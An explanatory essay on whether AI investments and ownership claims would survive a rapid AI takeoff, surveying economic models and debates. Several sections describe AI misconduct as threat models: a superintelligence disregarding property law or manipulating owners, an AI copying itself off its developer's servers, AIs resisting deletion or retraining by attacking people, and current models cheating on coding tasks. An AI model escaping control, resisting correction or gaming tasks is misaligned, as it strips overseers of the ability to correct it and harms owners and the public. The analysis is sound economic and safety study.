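# Investment returns and property rights under a rapid AI takeoff

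## What investors in AI are buying, and what a takeoff would change

Investors in artificial intelligence (AI) pay for computing equipment, electricity and research today in the hope of income later. Companies and their backers now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year this way. Some of them expect AI to speed up its own development soon, perhaps enough to make the economy as different from today's as an industrial economy is from a farming one. The equipment takes several years to earn back its cost, so this change could come before investors recover their money, and nobody knows whether shares, bonds or land titles would still entitle their holders to anything afterwards.

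### What the money buys

Much of the money goes into data centres, buildings that hold specialised chips and the cooling, networking and electrical equipment to run them. Companies use the chips to train AI models, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers on large amounts of data until it performs well, and to run the finished models for customers. The few companies that build and rent out computing on the largest scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, are called hyperscalers. A large data centre can draw as much electricity as a small city, so its operator often signs a power contract, which commits it to buy electricity for many years on set terms, usually even if it can't find customers for the computing.

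An investor can also buy into a laboratory, a company that develops the models. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. Much of a laboratory's spending leaves nothing that a creditor could sell. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments. A laboratory's share price therefore depends mostly on future profits. A buyer who wants a 10% annual return and expects no growth in profits would need profits of $100 billion a year, indefinitely, to justify paying $1 trillion.

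Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets. Accountants spread it over the asset's expected life as depreciation, so chips that cost 100 and are expected to last five years reduce reported profit by 20 a year. The five-year life is only an estimate, and if a much better chip comes out in year three, the old ones may lose their value sooner than accountants assumed.

The payback period is the time an investment takes to return its original outlay in cash. The required return is the yearly gain investors demand for tying up their money and bearing the risk. They also use it to discount future payments, which means converting them into their smaller value today. The user cost of capital is what an asset must earn in a year to be worth holding, and it equals the required return plus the asset's loss of value that year. For the chips above, with a required return of 10%, the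 user cost is 30 in the first year.

A share is a part of the ownership of a company. It usually carries a vote, and it entitles the holder to a portion of whatever remains after the company has paid its staff, suppliers, lenders and taxes. A bond is a loan that the lender can sell to someone else. The borrower owes interest and, on a set date, repayment. If the company fails, bondholders are paid before shareholders, but they never get more than the contract sets out, however well the company does. The capital share is the part of a country's income that goes to owners of assets rather than to workers.

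### Recursive self-improvement and transformative AI

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Cunningham and colleagues say the later term for this, "recursive self-improvement", plausibly came from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The term can cover more than a program that rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers working together on research, with the improvements from one cycle adding to the capacity for the next.

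People disagree about how strong this feedback must be to count as recursive self-improvement. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the economists who wrote the 2026 paper, found incompatible uses of the term in a note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Some people, including Elon Musk, apply it to any feedback from a model's abilities to its further improvement. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark set a stricter condition, that an AI system must design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and they say no such system exists yet. In all these uses, AI systems do AI research, so better AI makes further improvement faster. Investors can learn very little from an announcement that recursive self-improvement "has begun" unless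 the speaker says which meaning they intend.

Cunningham and colleagues prefer to ask about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI's own research keeps speeding up progress without ever more outside money, chips or staff. The difference matters to investors because a laboratory must keep raising or earning money as long as progress depends on more chips every year. The paper includes a slower loop of this kind, in which better AI brings in revenue that buys more computing. A laboratory with self-sustaining acceleration could keep progressing on the chips it already had, so it would depend less on its investors.

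Faster research inside a laboratory does not immediately transform the economy outside it. Anthropic concedes this, noting that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. AI that does transform the economy, at least as much as the industrial revolution did, is called transformative AI. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving. In *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser (2019) reported that most people who encountered the definition pictured something much too small. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than anything around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

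The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, attributes to Holden Karnofsky a version that requires a transition of that size in a much shorter time. METR lists weaker economic yardsticks for advanced AI, including world growth of 10% a year and, weaker still, $100 billion in profits. Profits of that size would benefit shareholders without changing property rights.

### Fast and slow takeoff

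Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. A takeoff is fast if it takes months and slow if it takes many years, though older writing uses different cutoffs. In *Superintelligence* (2014), for example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "fast" for minutes to days and "slow" for decades or centuries.

Measuring a takeoff's speed by its duration is hard when nobody can say what day it starts. In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) proposed a test based on economic statistics. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If the one-year doubling comes first, the takeoff is fast. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, world output now doubles about every 25 years. That is growth of just under 3% a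 year, whereas doubling in four years requires about 19%. In a slow takeoff, everyone would live through several years of growth faster than any in the modern record before output doubled in a single year.

Christiano expected the slow path because a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build, so it should come earlier, and it would already have a large effect. Yudkowsky replies that some inventions have no useful half-version (his standard example is the nuclear bomb), and that regulators may keep useful but imperfect AI off the market until the powerful kind exists. The historical record slightly favors Christiano. Daniel Kokotajlo, in a study for the research group AI Impacts, checked estimates of world output back to prehistory and found two apparent exceptions to the slow pattern, in which output doubled without an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long: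 between 4000 and 3000 BC, and probably between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Estimates for periods this early are very rough.

AI progress can be steady, with no sudden jump, and still fail the test for a slow takeoff. A commenter on the forum post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a simple case in which AI output adds to human output and triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from equalling human output to three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from almost nothing to parity, which with a little human growth also doubled the total, so the takeoff just counts as slow. If AI output instead grows fivefold every year, the takeoff counts as fast. The one-year doubling then starts when AI output is a third of human output, and total output has grown by only about a third over the previous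 four years.

The same commenter thinks the test will depend largely on how much AI earns before it becomes transformative. Revenue in the tens of trillions of dollars would make a slow takeoff very likely, while tens or hundreds of billions would leave the question open. Takeoff speed therefore matters to investors, because customers pay a great deal for AI before it becomes transformative if takeoff is slow, but may not have time to if it is fast. A measure from Open Philanthropy counts the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Because this measure excludes sales, it could show a takeoff well under way when very little of the money had come in.

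### Claims and the people who enforce them

A claim is a legal right to future income or control, such as a share, a bond, a lease or a title to land. It is worth something only while somebody enforces it. Within a country, the government does this. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) refers to Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only protects people, property and contracts. The paper is about the settlement of distant galaxies, where no such authority could act in time, but a shareholder in a data centre also depends on enforcement. She cannot physically take her share of the chips, so she relies on a register of owners, directors who obey the law, and courts backed by police.

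An investor can lose in three ways. First, the asset may earn too little. If the price of computing collapses, her chips will be worth almost nothing, even if they still run and the courts still enforce her ownership.

Dilution or taxes may also reduce what an investor receives. If she owns 10 of a company's 100 shares and the directors issue another 100 to themselves, she keeps her shares, but her part of the profits drops from 10% to 5%. A heavy tax on profits has much the same effect without changing who owns the shares.

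Or enforcement may stop because a government seizes the data centre, the insiders who control the AI ignore the shareholders, or the AI itself takes over the assets. The last is the usual fear about misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The essay *On Owning Galaxies* attacks the idea that shares would survive a takeoff. One commenter defends that idea as one possible scenario but grants that with misaligned AI "obviously nobody gets anything".

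Expropriation is the taking of property or its income without full compensation, whether by a state, by company insiders or by an AI. It includes both outright seizure and directors giving themselves shares. People with the power to expropriate often hold back. One reason, Guive argues in *The case for AI property rights*, is that everyone who relies on stable property fears being next if expropriation becomes normal. This restraint depends on that reliance, so a government or an AI that no longer needed anyone else's investment would have less reason to worry about the precedent.

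### The investor's problem

All of this fits into one formula for the expected value of an investment, the average of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

expected value = cash received before takeoff + (probability that others honour the claim × its value afterwards), with every amount discounted to today.

In symbols, with takeoff at the end of year *T*:

$$EV = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{C_t}{(1+r)^t} + \frac{p\,V}{(1+r)^T}$$

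Here *C* is the cash received each year, *r* is the required return, *p* is the probability that others honour the claim, and *V* is what the claim is worth if they do. If the asset earns too little, both *C* and *V* are lower. Dilution and taxes after takeoff also lower *V*. If enforcement breaks down, *p* falls.

In an invented example that ignores discounting, an outlay of 100 returns 30 a year for five years, so without a takeoff the payback period is three years and four months. If takeoff comes after year two, the investor has received 60 and needs 40 more. If the claim would then be worth 400, a 10% chance that others honour it is enough to break even on average, because 10% of 400 is 40. If the claim would be worth nothing, no probability is enough. The table varies the takeoff date and adds a claim worth 50.

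| Takeoff after | Cash received | Still to recover | Probability needed if worth 400 | If worth 50 | If worth nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 30 | 70 | 17.5% | no probability suffices | no probability suffices |
| Year 2 | 60 | 40 | 10% | 80% | no probability suffices |
| Year 3 | 90 | 10 | 2.5% | 20% | no probability suffices |
| Year 4 | 120 | 0 | already recovered | already recovered | already recovered |

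The claim worth 50 could be a bond on which the borrower still owes that sum. Its holder cannot share in a boom, so after year two she needs an 80% chance of enforcement, while a shareholder with a claim worth 400 needs only 10%. Discounting raises these required probabilities. At a required return of 10% a year, the shareholder's rises from 10% to about 14.5%. An investor also cannot choose *p* and *V* separately. AI powerful enough to quadruple the value of a data centre may also be powerful enough to make its legal owners irrelevant, so a high *V* may come with a low *p*.

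There are three views of what a takeoff would do to investors. The first is that ownership survives and owners of capital gain most, because AI takes over the work that now earns wages. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, summarise a model by Restrepo in which labour's share of income approaches zero. The second view, which *On Owning Galaxies* supports, is that a fast takeoff voids existing ownership claims, however much the underlying assets can produce. The third is that the claims hold but earn little, because intelligence becomes an abundant commodity and competition passes most of the gain to customers.

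## The view that ownership survives and capital owners gain most

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) argues that once machines can do the work people now do, the owners of machines will receive nearly all income. Philip Trammell is an economist at Stanford and at Epoch, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, and Dwarkesh Patel hosts an interview podcast. Unless governments redistribute heavily, they write, "approximately everything will eventually belong to those who are wealthiest when the transition occurs", or to their heirs. They do not forecast when machines will reach this level, and their argument applies to a slow takeoff as well as a fast one.

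Their title refers to the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future, because AI will change how much machines depend on workers.

### Why income would move to capital

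Until now, machines and workers have each been more productive with the other. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as owners buy more hammers, each hammer earns less and labor becomes more valuable. Trammell and Patel compare capital owners to people who own the only oases in a desert. Any one owner can earn more by digging another well, but if they all dig until water is abundant, its price falls proportionally more than the quantity rises, and their combined income drops. Robots that can run and repair other robots would remove this limit, because an extra robot would stay useful without an extra worker.

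Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It is the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of capital to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital. The standard formula that holds σ fixed is the constant-elasticity production function:

$$Y=\left[\alpha K^{\theta}+(1-\alpha)L^{\theta}\right]^{1/\theta},\qquad \theta=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

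Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour and α is the weight on capital. If a machine and a worker each earn what one more of them would add to output, the capital share is

$$s_K=\frac{\alpha K^{\theta}}{\alpha K^{\theta}+(1-\alpha)L^{\theta}}$$

Suppose α is one third and the economy starts with one unit of capital per worker, so the capital share is 33%. Capital per worker then rises 100-fold. If σ is 2, θ is ½ and 100 to the power ½ is 10, so the share becomes (10/3) ÷ (10/3 + 2/3), or about 83%. If σ is 0.5, θ is −1 and 100 to the power −1 is 0.01, so the share falls to about 0.5%. The same formula yields wages and the income from each machine. In the table, every column after the second shows a multiple of the starting level.

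| Elasticity σ | Capital share | Output | Wage | Income per machine | Total capital income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 33% | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0.05 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 83% | 16 | 4 | 0.4 | 40 |
| No limit (perfect substitutes) | 98% | 34 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

At an elasticity of 2, owners as a group earn 40 times as much as before, but income per machine falls by 60%. An investor who never adds to her holdings would therefore lose income unless better technology makes each machine more productive. Wages also quadruple, although workers' share of income falls from 67% to 17%. Trammell and Patel accept that pay could be very high after full automation; their claim is about shares of income.

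Historical evidence puts σ below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital in the United States does not easily replace labour. They add that the capital share in rich countries has stayed between 20% and 40%, and that inventors have mostly looked for ways to save labour, which makes sense only if labour is the scarce input. This evidence counts against Piketty's account of history. It also means that Trammell and Patel's own forecast depends on AI raising σ above a threshold that it has not crossed in the historical data.

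*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) separates AI software from the physical capital it runs on or operates, such as chips and robots. In the paper's model, if AI remains a tool that people must direct, the share of income going to AI software shrinks towards zero. If AI can do every essential task alone, physical capital becomes the bottleneck because software multiplies faster than hardware. Physical capital's share of income then rises towards 100%, so its owners could gain far more than the owners of AI software.

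### What high returns do to wealth gaps

Higher returns make differences in ownership grow faster. Over ten years with everything reinvested, $100 grows to about $163 at a 5% return and to about $1,379 at 30%. People with nothing invested don't earn these returns, and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

Differences in saving also matter more when returns are high. At a 5% annual return, a person who reinvests all her returns ends the decade with 27% more than someone who started with the same sum and reinvested half. At 30%, she ends with 3.4 times as much. In an economy that depends on labour, extra saving lowers returns and raises wages, which counteracts this divergence. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would remove this effect, so the most patient savers would keep getting richer relative to everyone else.

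They measure current inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. The richest 1% of households own 54% of those shares, and the poorer half own 1%. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

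However, people do not all hold the same mix of assets. The poorer half of Americans have about half of their wealth in housing, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making chips or robots. Large investors can also buy into private companies while they are growing fastest. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell was less worried about this in a discussion that Patel hosted in June 2026. Trammell noted that most of the market is still public, and he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to list their shares before long.

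Great fortunes have compounded before without taking over the economy. Trammell and Patel attribute this to heirs and foundations eventually spending the money, and they expect longer lives and stricter trusts to make such spending rarer. Patel added in the discussion that, before index funds existed, an investor could easily miss the very small part of the economy of a century ago that produced most of the value created since. Capital owners as a group can therefore gain enormously while most individual portfolios fall behind.

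### Money and copied talent

L Rudolf L reaches a similar conclusion by a different route in the essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Rudolf L starts by observing that it is easier to buy factories than to hire outstanding people. Investors who lack expertise in a field often cannot tell who is good at it. Outstanding people are also rare, and many care more about their own projects than about the highest offer. For example, Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had much more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX dominates the industry.

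AI that can replace workers would remove these obstacles. Once one AI has proved to be an excellent researcher, anyone who can pay for the computing can run copies of it, and the copies will work on whatever the buyer chooses. A venture capital fund could start hundreds of companies run by AI without first finding a human founder. People with talent but no money would lose their usual way of becoming rich, while for those with money, "capital now trivially converts into superhuman labour in any field". Rudolf L also expects money to survive unless a single AI plans the whole economy, because separate parties need prices to trade with one another.

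But copying would help every investor at once. If a hundred funds run the same AI founder, they will compete for the same customers, and Rudolf L expects this kind of competition to make talent cheap. The argument gives good reason to think that people with money will do better than people without it, but much less reason to expect a high return on each dollar invested.

### Work that people want people to do

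Machines can fully substitute for workers only if they can perform every task and customers accept the result. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, argued in Patel's discussion that some services are worth more because a person provides them. He calls these the relational sector and includes ordinary jobs in which only one part needs a person, such as a doctor explaining a diagnosis. In an experiment by Imas and colleagues, people bid real money for an art print and valued a unique print much more if a person had made it. When the researchers told participants that there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell sharply and the price of the AI-made print did not change.

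In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows that even a mild preference of this kind could be enough to preserve the labour share. In the example, the satisfaction people get from machine-made goods *K* and human-made goods *L* is

$$u=10\,(1-e^{-K})+(1-e^{-L})$$

Machines can do almost everything except work such as singing or playing football. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction, and human-made goods only one. But people eventually have all the machine-made goods they want, and the price of one more then falls faster than the quantity rises. With *L* fixed at 1, labour's share of spending therefore rises from about 9% when *K* is 1 to 52% when *K* is 5 and 99% when *K* is 10.

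Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to fall towards zero, mainly because inventors keep creating new things that people want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have reasoned that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their income on singers. A thousand years later, singers still receive a negligible share of income because people now want cars and telephones. Human concerts also compete with machine-made entertainment for people's time, and if that entertainment becomes good enough, people may decline a concert even when it is free.

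One could object that songs and horses are poor guides to an economy in which the whole appeal of a service is that a human provides it. Trammell concedes that even a vast effort might never produce a machine footballer whom people would rather watch than Lionel Messi. But he cites a study of US data by Joachim Hubmer, which found that richer households spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, and that the labour share fell anyway because firms found so many new uses for capital. Imas questions whether the share has fallen at all, since official accounting methods have changed. He also says that nobody has collected data on how much people would pay to keep a person involved in each kind of service, which would settle the matter.

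A few committed savers could also decide the outcome. Even if most people wanted nothing more from machines, those who never tired of accumulating wealth would reinvest almost everything, and the economy would increasingly reflect what they chose to buy. Imas answered that rich people usually accumulate wealth to win admiration and end up spending it on things like libraries. He granted that a few exceptions could still decide the outcome if wealth were concentrated enough.

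### Returns that stay high as capital piles up

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise the capital share to 70% or 80% but denies that it must approach 100%. If labour keeps some value, the share can approach 100% only if capital grows without limit. People will keep adding capital only while the next machine earns at least its user cost, which is its loss of value plus the return savers want. Advanced AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year, mostly because better models make it obsolete. If savers want a 3% return, each new machine must earn 33% of its price every year, however many machines already exist.

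Under the constant-elasticity formula, with an elasticity of 2 and a weight of one third, the income from each machine never falls below a third of its starting level. For that income to stay above 33% of the machine's price forever, it would have to start at 99% or more, unless technology steadily made machines more productive or cheaper to build. Cheaper machines make it easier for new investment to reach that return, but they also reduce the value of the machines that investors already own. As Albrecht points out, the progress that makes AI a better substitute for labour therefore shortens the useful life of AI equipment.

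Trammell and Patel expect returns far above 5%, because robot factories that could build more factories without human help would multiply quickly. They acknowledge that computer chips already lose about 30% of their value a year, compared with 5% to 10% for capital in general by an old rule of thumb. In the later Forethought essay, Trammell notes that a labour share that settled below 5% would have much the same consequences as a share of zero. Albrecht's objection is strong against the claim that capital owners will receive all income, but they could still receive most of what workers now receive even if he is right.

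A high return measured in machines can still be a low return for the owner. In the discussion with Imas, Trammell gave the example of one robot becoming 100 within a year, a return of close to 10,000% in robots. If the price of a robot also falls by 99% relative to a ballet ticket, the owner can buy exactly as many tickets as before. She is better off only if she wants things that robots can make. Standard growth models leave out this effect because they treat machines and consumer goods as one product with one price.

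The economist Garett Jones takes this reasoning further. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) quotes two cases in which very advanced AI drives the capital share to zero. If capital and labour remain strong complements, a huge increase in capital makes it nearly worthless, as in the first row of the table above. If AI instead works as a copy of free human workers, capital could become so plentiful that it has no price, like air. Tyler Cowen, who wrote the post, describes this as a thought experiment and adds that it is premature to expect the labour share to fall near zero. One weakness of the comparison with air is that people would stop building machines long before the return reached zero, unless machines cost nothing to make.

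### Enforcement as an assumption

Trammell and Patel argue that ownership claims will be highly valuable after takeoff, but they mostly assume that someone will enforce them. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi lists their unstated assumptions: that people remain the main holders of capital, that people can still make sensible investment decisions when AI far outthinks them, and that others respect private property without limit. He agrees that their conclusion follows if these assumptions all hold, but doubts that they will.

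Owners could lose their position without anyone breaking the law. In a comment on the original essay, Jan Kulveit argues that AI systems would know more than people about new kinds of assets and could gradually acquire most of them through ordinary investment. Trammell and Patel's own reasoning, that wealth goes to whoever saves most and invests best, supports the same conclusion if AI systems can own property.

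Trammell and Patel argue that democratic government could survive because people who are no longer needed for production might still be able to cause enough damage to demand a say. Kulveit replies that this threat weakens as states come to depend on machines, which biological weapons do not harm. Even if Trammell and Patel are right, a public with that much power over the state could vote to take much of the owners' wealth, and they themselves recommend a high, progressive tax on capital.

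## The view that a fast takeoff voids existing claims

An essayist on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, argues that no one will enforce existing ownership claims after a fast takeoff, and mocks investors who expect to trade shares in OpenAI for moons and galaxies. If the essayist is right, *p* in the investor's formula would fall almost to zero, however large *V* became.

### Why old titles might not bind a superintelligence

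The argument starts from the fact that a claim depends on enforcement. Owners who are rich but weak often lose what they own when no stronger party protects them. The essayist's example is the Aztec empire, which lost its gold to the militarily stronger Spanish.

A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, could defeat any police force or army. Nobody could then enforce a property right against it, or against a chief executive whom it obeyed. A board of directors might prove its legal right to shut the AI down but have no way to make the AI comply. This argument assumes that one AI, or several acting together, gets ahead of everyone else. If takeoff is slow enough for many companies and governments to have AIs of similar strength, an AI that seized property could still be punished.

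The argument also has to show that an AI able to ignore property law would have a motive to do so. The essayist imagines the AI choosing between using the universe for its own purposes and handing it to people who might later replace it with a newer model, and thinks very few goals would favour handing it over. That is plausible for an AI with ambitions of its own. But an AI whose only goal was to carry out its owners' instructions would gain nothing by using the universe for itself, so the conclusion depends on developers failing to build an AI of that kind.

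Respect for contracts might not protect owners either, because a sufficiently persuasive AI could get people to sign away everything they own in documents that any court would uphold. An owner could hire an AI adviser to check the terms, but this would protect her only if the adviser was loyal to her.

Investors could lose their claims even under a benevolent AI. The essayist sees no reason why an AI that cared about everyone's interests would keep whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it took charge. One commenter replies that people with different values will want separate resources to use as they choose, and that this is a form of property, but concedes that shares in AI companies may not determine who gets what.

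Even commenters who dispute the essay often defend only a modest position. One gives a chance of around 1% or 2% that a company's board will control a superintelligence and, out of a sense of duty, divide its services among the shareholders. This is only a guess, but it can be used to estimate how much an investor would have to gain. The investor in the earlier example had spent 100 and still had 40 to recover after two years. To break even, before discounting, she would need her claim to be worth 2,000 after takeoff if the probability is 2%, or 4,000 if it is 1%.

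### An AI that follows its published rules

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in the comments that institutions could survive a takeoff because nobody would have time to replace them. OpenAI, for example, publishes a specification of how its models should behave and trains them to follow it. Alexander expects future specifications to resemble instructions to a good remote worker: serve customers, obey national law, avoid embarrassing the company, and defer to a board that can change the rules.

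The time between AI that can do a remote worker's job and superintelligence may be too short for anyone to devise an alternative to having AI obey the law. A superintelligence would then start out obeying the law, including property law. The executives and politicians it advised would mostly be rich people who liked the existing order. A fast takeoff would therefore help owners, because a revolution takes time to organise. This argument applies only if developers have aligned the AI.

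Several commenters doubt that AIs would follow the rules that far. One points out that current models cheat on programming tasks, and concludes that they haven't absorbed their instructions and won't follow them in new situations. Alexander concedes that today's models are only partly aligned, but says that every other method of alignment is unfinished too. Another commenter attributes the cheating more narrowly to training on programming tasks, which often rewards it. Researchers have found that such cheating can lead to other bad behaviour, and that they can reduce it by changing the instructions a model receives during training.

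The essayist objects that OpenAI wrote its specification for chatbots. Under the specification, for instance, models should not act as enforcers of the law, and an AI could follow that rule while someone else seized a data centre. Owners in Alexander's scenario would therefore still depend on working governments for protection.

Shareholders also have almost no say in what a specification contains. Engineers and executives write it, so one commenter thinks that any property surviving a takeoff would exist at the executives' discretion. Alexander answers that no executive could take control without help from many other powerful people, some of them large shareholders, and that a group this big might keep using money for the same reasons societies use it now. This is some reason to expect wealth to survive in general, but much less reason to expect the survival of savings in a pension fund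 that no member of the group cares about.

### When the asset can escape

An investor in an AI company can lose most of her money even if every court keeps working, because the company's most valuable asset, its AI, may be able to escape. Mark Xu develops this argument in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, drawing on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman. In his example, a company called Alpha spends $1 trillion to create an AI called Alice, which then copies itself onto the internet.

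Alice could threaten Alpha even though Alpha owns vastly more money and computers. Xu compares Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. Even if the employee's wealth doubled relative to the fund's every year, catching up would take 13 years. But the employee also knows the fund's trading strategies, and this knowledge could be worth about a tenth of the fund. Alice takes even more, because a copy of Alice is the product that Alpha sells.

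Xu estimates that the copy would be worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to a competitor, Beta. He assumes that a monopoly on Alice is worth one to three times what Alpha spent, that competition halves the total profits, and that Beta wins 10% to 50% of the market. The upper figure seems to leave out the halving, which would reduce it to $750 billion.

Alpha's shareholders would lose money even if Beta gained little. If the monopoly was worth $2 trillion and Beta takes 30% of a market that is now half as profitable, Alpha is worth $700 billion, 65% less than before. Its value falls even though the shareholders still own all their shares and Alpha still owns all its chips.

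Xu acknowledges that Beta would be using stolen property and that its customers might not trust an AI that had already escaped once, but notes that Beta might operate in a country where Alpha couldn't sell. Unlike the LessWrong essayist's argument, Xu's works best in a slow takeoff. If investors see powerful AI coming, they will put money into it until the market for such models makes up a sizeable part of the world's wealth, and an escaped copy will be correspondingly valuable.

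### A game with and without trade

Even if people can't force AIs to respect property, AIs might do so out of self-interest. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that governments should let advanced AIs make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. Their aim is to prevent a war between people and AIs, and protecting investors would be a side effect.

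Under current law, an AI is its developer's property. A developer whose AI pursues unwanted goals will want to delete or retrain it, because a replacement with better goals would be worth more. Either would prevent the AI from achieving its goals, so it has reason to resist and to disable anyone who might help the developer. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which AIs and people each choose whether to attack, which means trying to disempower the other side permanently. Each cell below lists the payoff to AIs first and the payoff to people second.

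| Without rights | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs leave people alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Whatever people do, AIs do better by attacking. They get 1,000 rather than 0 if people attack, and 5,000 rather than 3,000 if people don't. People face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given each of them 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are invented, but the result depends only on their ranking.

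A peace treaty between people and AIs would be unenforceable, because after a successful attack no court would remain to punish the attacker. A law against deleting AIs prevents war only for some payoffs. Suppose the law makes people who exploit an obedient AI leave it 1,500 and keep 3,500. AIs then prefer obedience to war, which gives them 1,000, and people prefer exploiting AIs to leaving them alone, which gives people 3,000. But if exploitation yields only 3,999 in total, no division can exceed both of those alternatives, and both sides go back to attacking.

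Contracts are more promising because trade creates new value. An AI might invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time that it can use as it likes. In the model, each side gains 3 from every exchange, and they can keep trading until one of them attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it would have gained from a surprise attack.

| With trade | People attack | People trade |
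|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs trade** | 0, 5,000 | 5,001, 5,001 |

If an AI expects people to trade, it now does best by trading too. If it expects an attack, it still does best by attacking, so war remains possible. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this but argue that the gains from trade will be large enough to make peace the natural choice. With the payoffs in the table, each side should trade only if it is more than 99.9% sure that the other will, but if trade were worth 10,000 to each side, 17% would be enough. Salib and Goldstein would grant rights before AIs become dangerous, so that AIs have less reason to fear an attack.

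They leave out discounting, and write that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were necessary. That is true only if both sides are very patient. If *g* is the gain from each exchange, *W* the gain from a surprise attack, and δ the present value of receiving 1 an exchange later, endless trade beats attacking only when

$$\frac{g}{1-\delta} > W$$

With *g* at 3 and *W* at 5,000, δ must be above 0.9994. If the two sides make one exchange a day, a party that discounts the future by more than about 25% a year does better by attacking. An AI that expects its developer to replace it within months would discount the future much more steeply.

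Existing owners could also lose most of what they have under a peace settlement. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy a fifth of all resources and that people and AIs are equally likely to win. Each side expects 40% of the original total from war, and should accept any settlement that gives it more. If AIs had a 90% chance of winning, people would expect only 8% from war. Both sides would then prefer peace on any terms that left people with between 8% and 28% of the world's resources.

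### Property as a rule that AIs would want to keep

Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to spare people because people can do useful work. Guive Assadi's proposal is meant for people who own property but do no work. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, he imagines a future in which people live off land, shares and bonds while AIs do all the work. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories.

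Assadi sees property as a coordination device. It settles who may use a house, so people don't have to look for an empty one every day, and it gives a restaurant owner a reason to keep the floor clean. All the property in Alaska is worth about $1 trillion, and the other 49 states have enough votes to amend the constitution and take it. He thinks they refrain mainly because each fears it would be next, and that AIs owning property under the same rules would leave human owners alone for the same reason.

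The biologist John Maynard Smith used a simple game to explain how such a rule could arise without a government. Suppose two equally strong animals compete for a territory worth 4 points, and losing a fight means an injury worth −10. If both always fight, each gets −3 on average. If whoever arrived first keeps the territory, and each is first half the time, they average 2. An intruder that breaks this rule against an owner who fights back can expect −3 instead of 0, so it does better by following the rule. But an intruder strong enough to always win without injury gets 4 by fighting, so the rule doesn't protect an owner that is much weaker.

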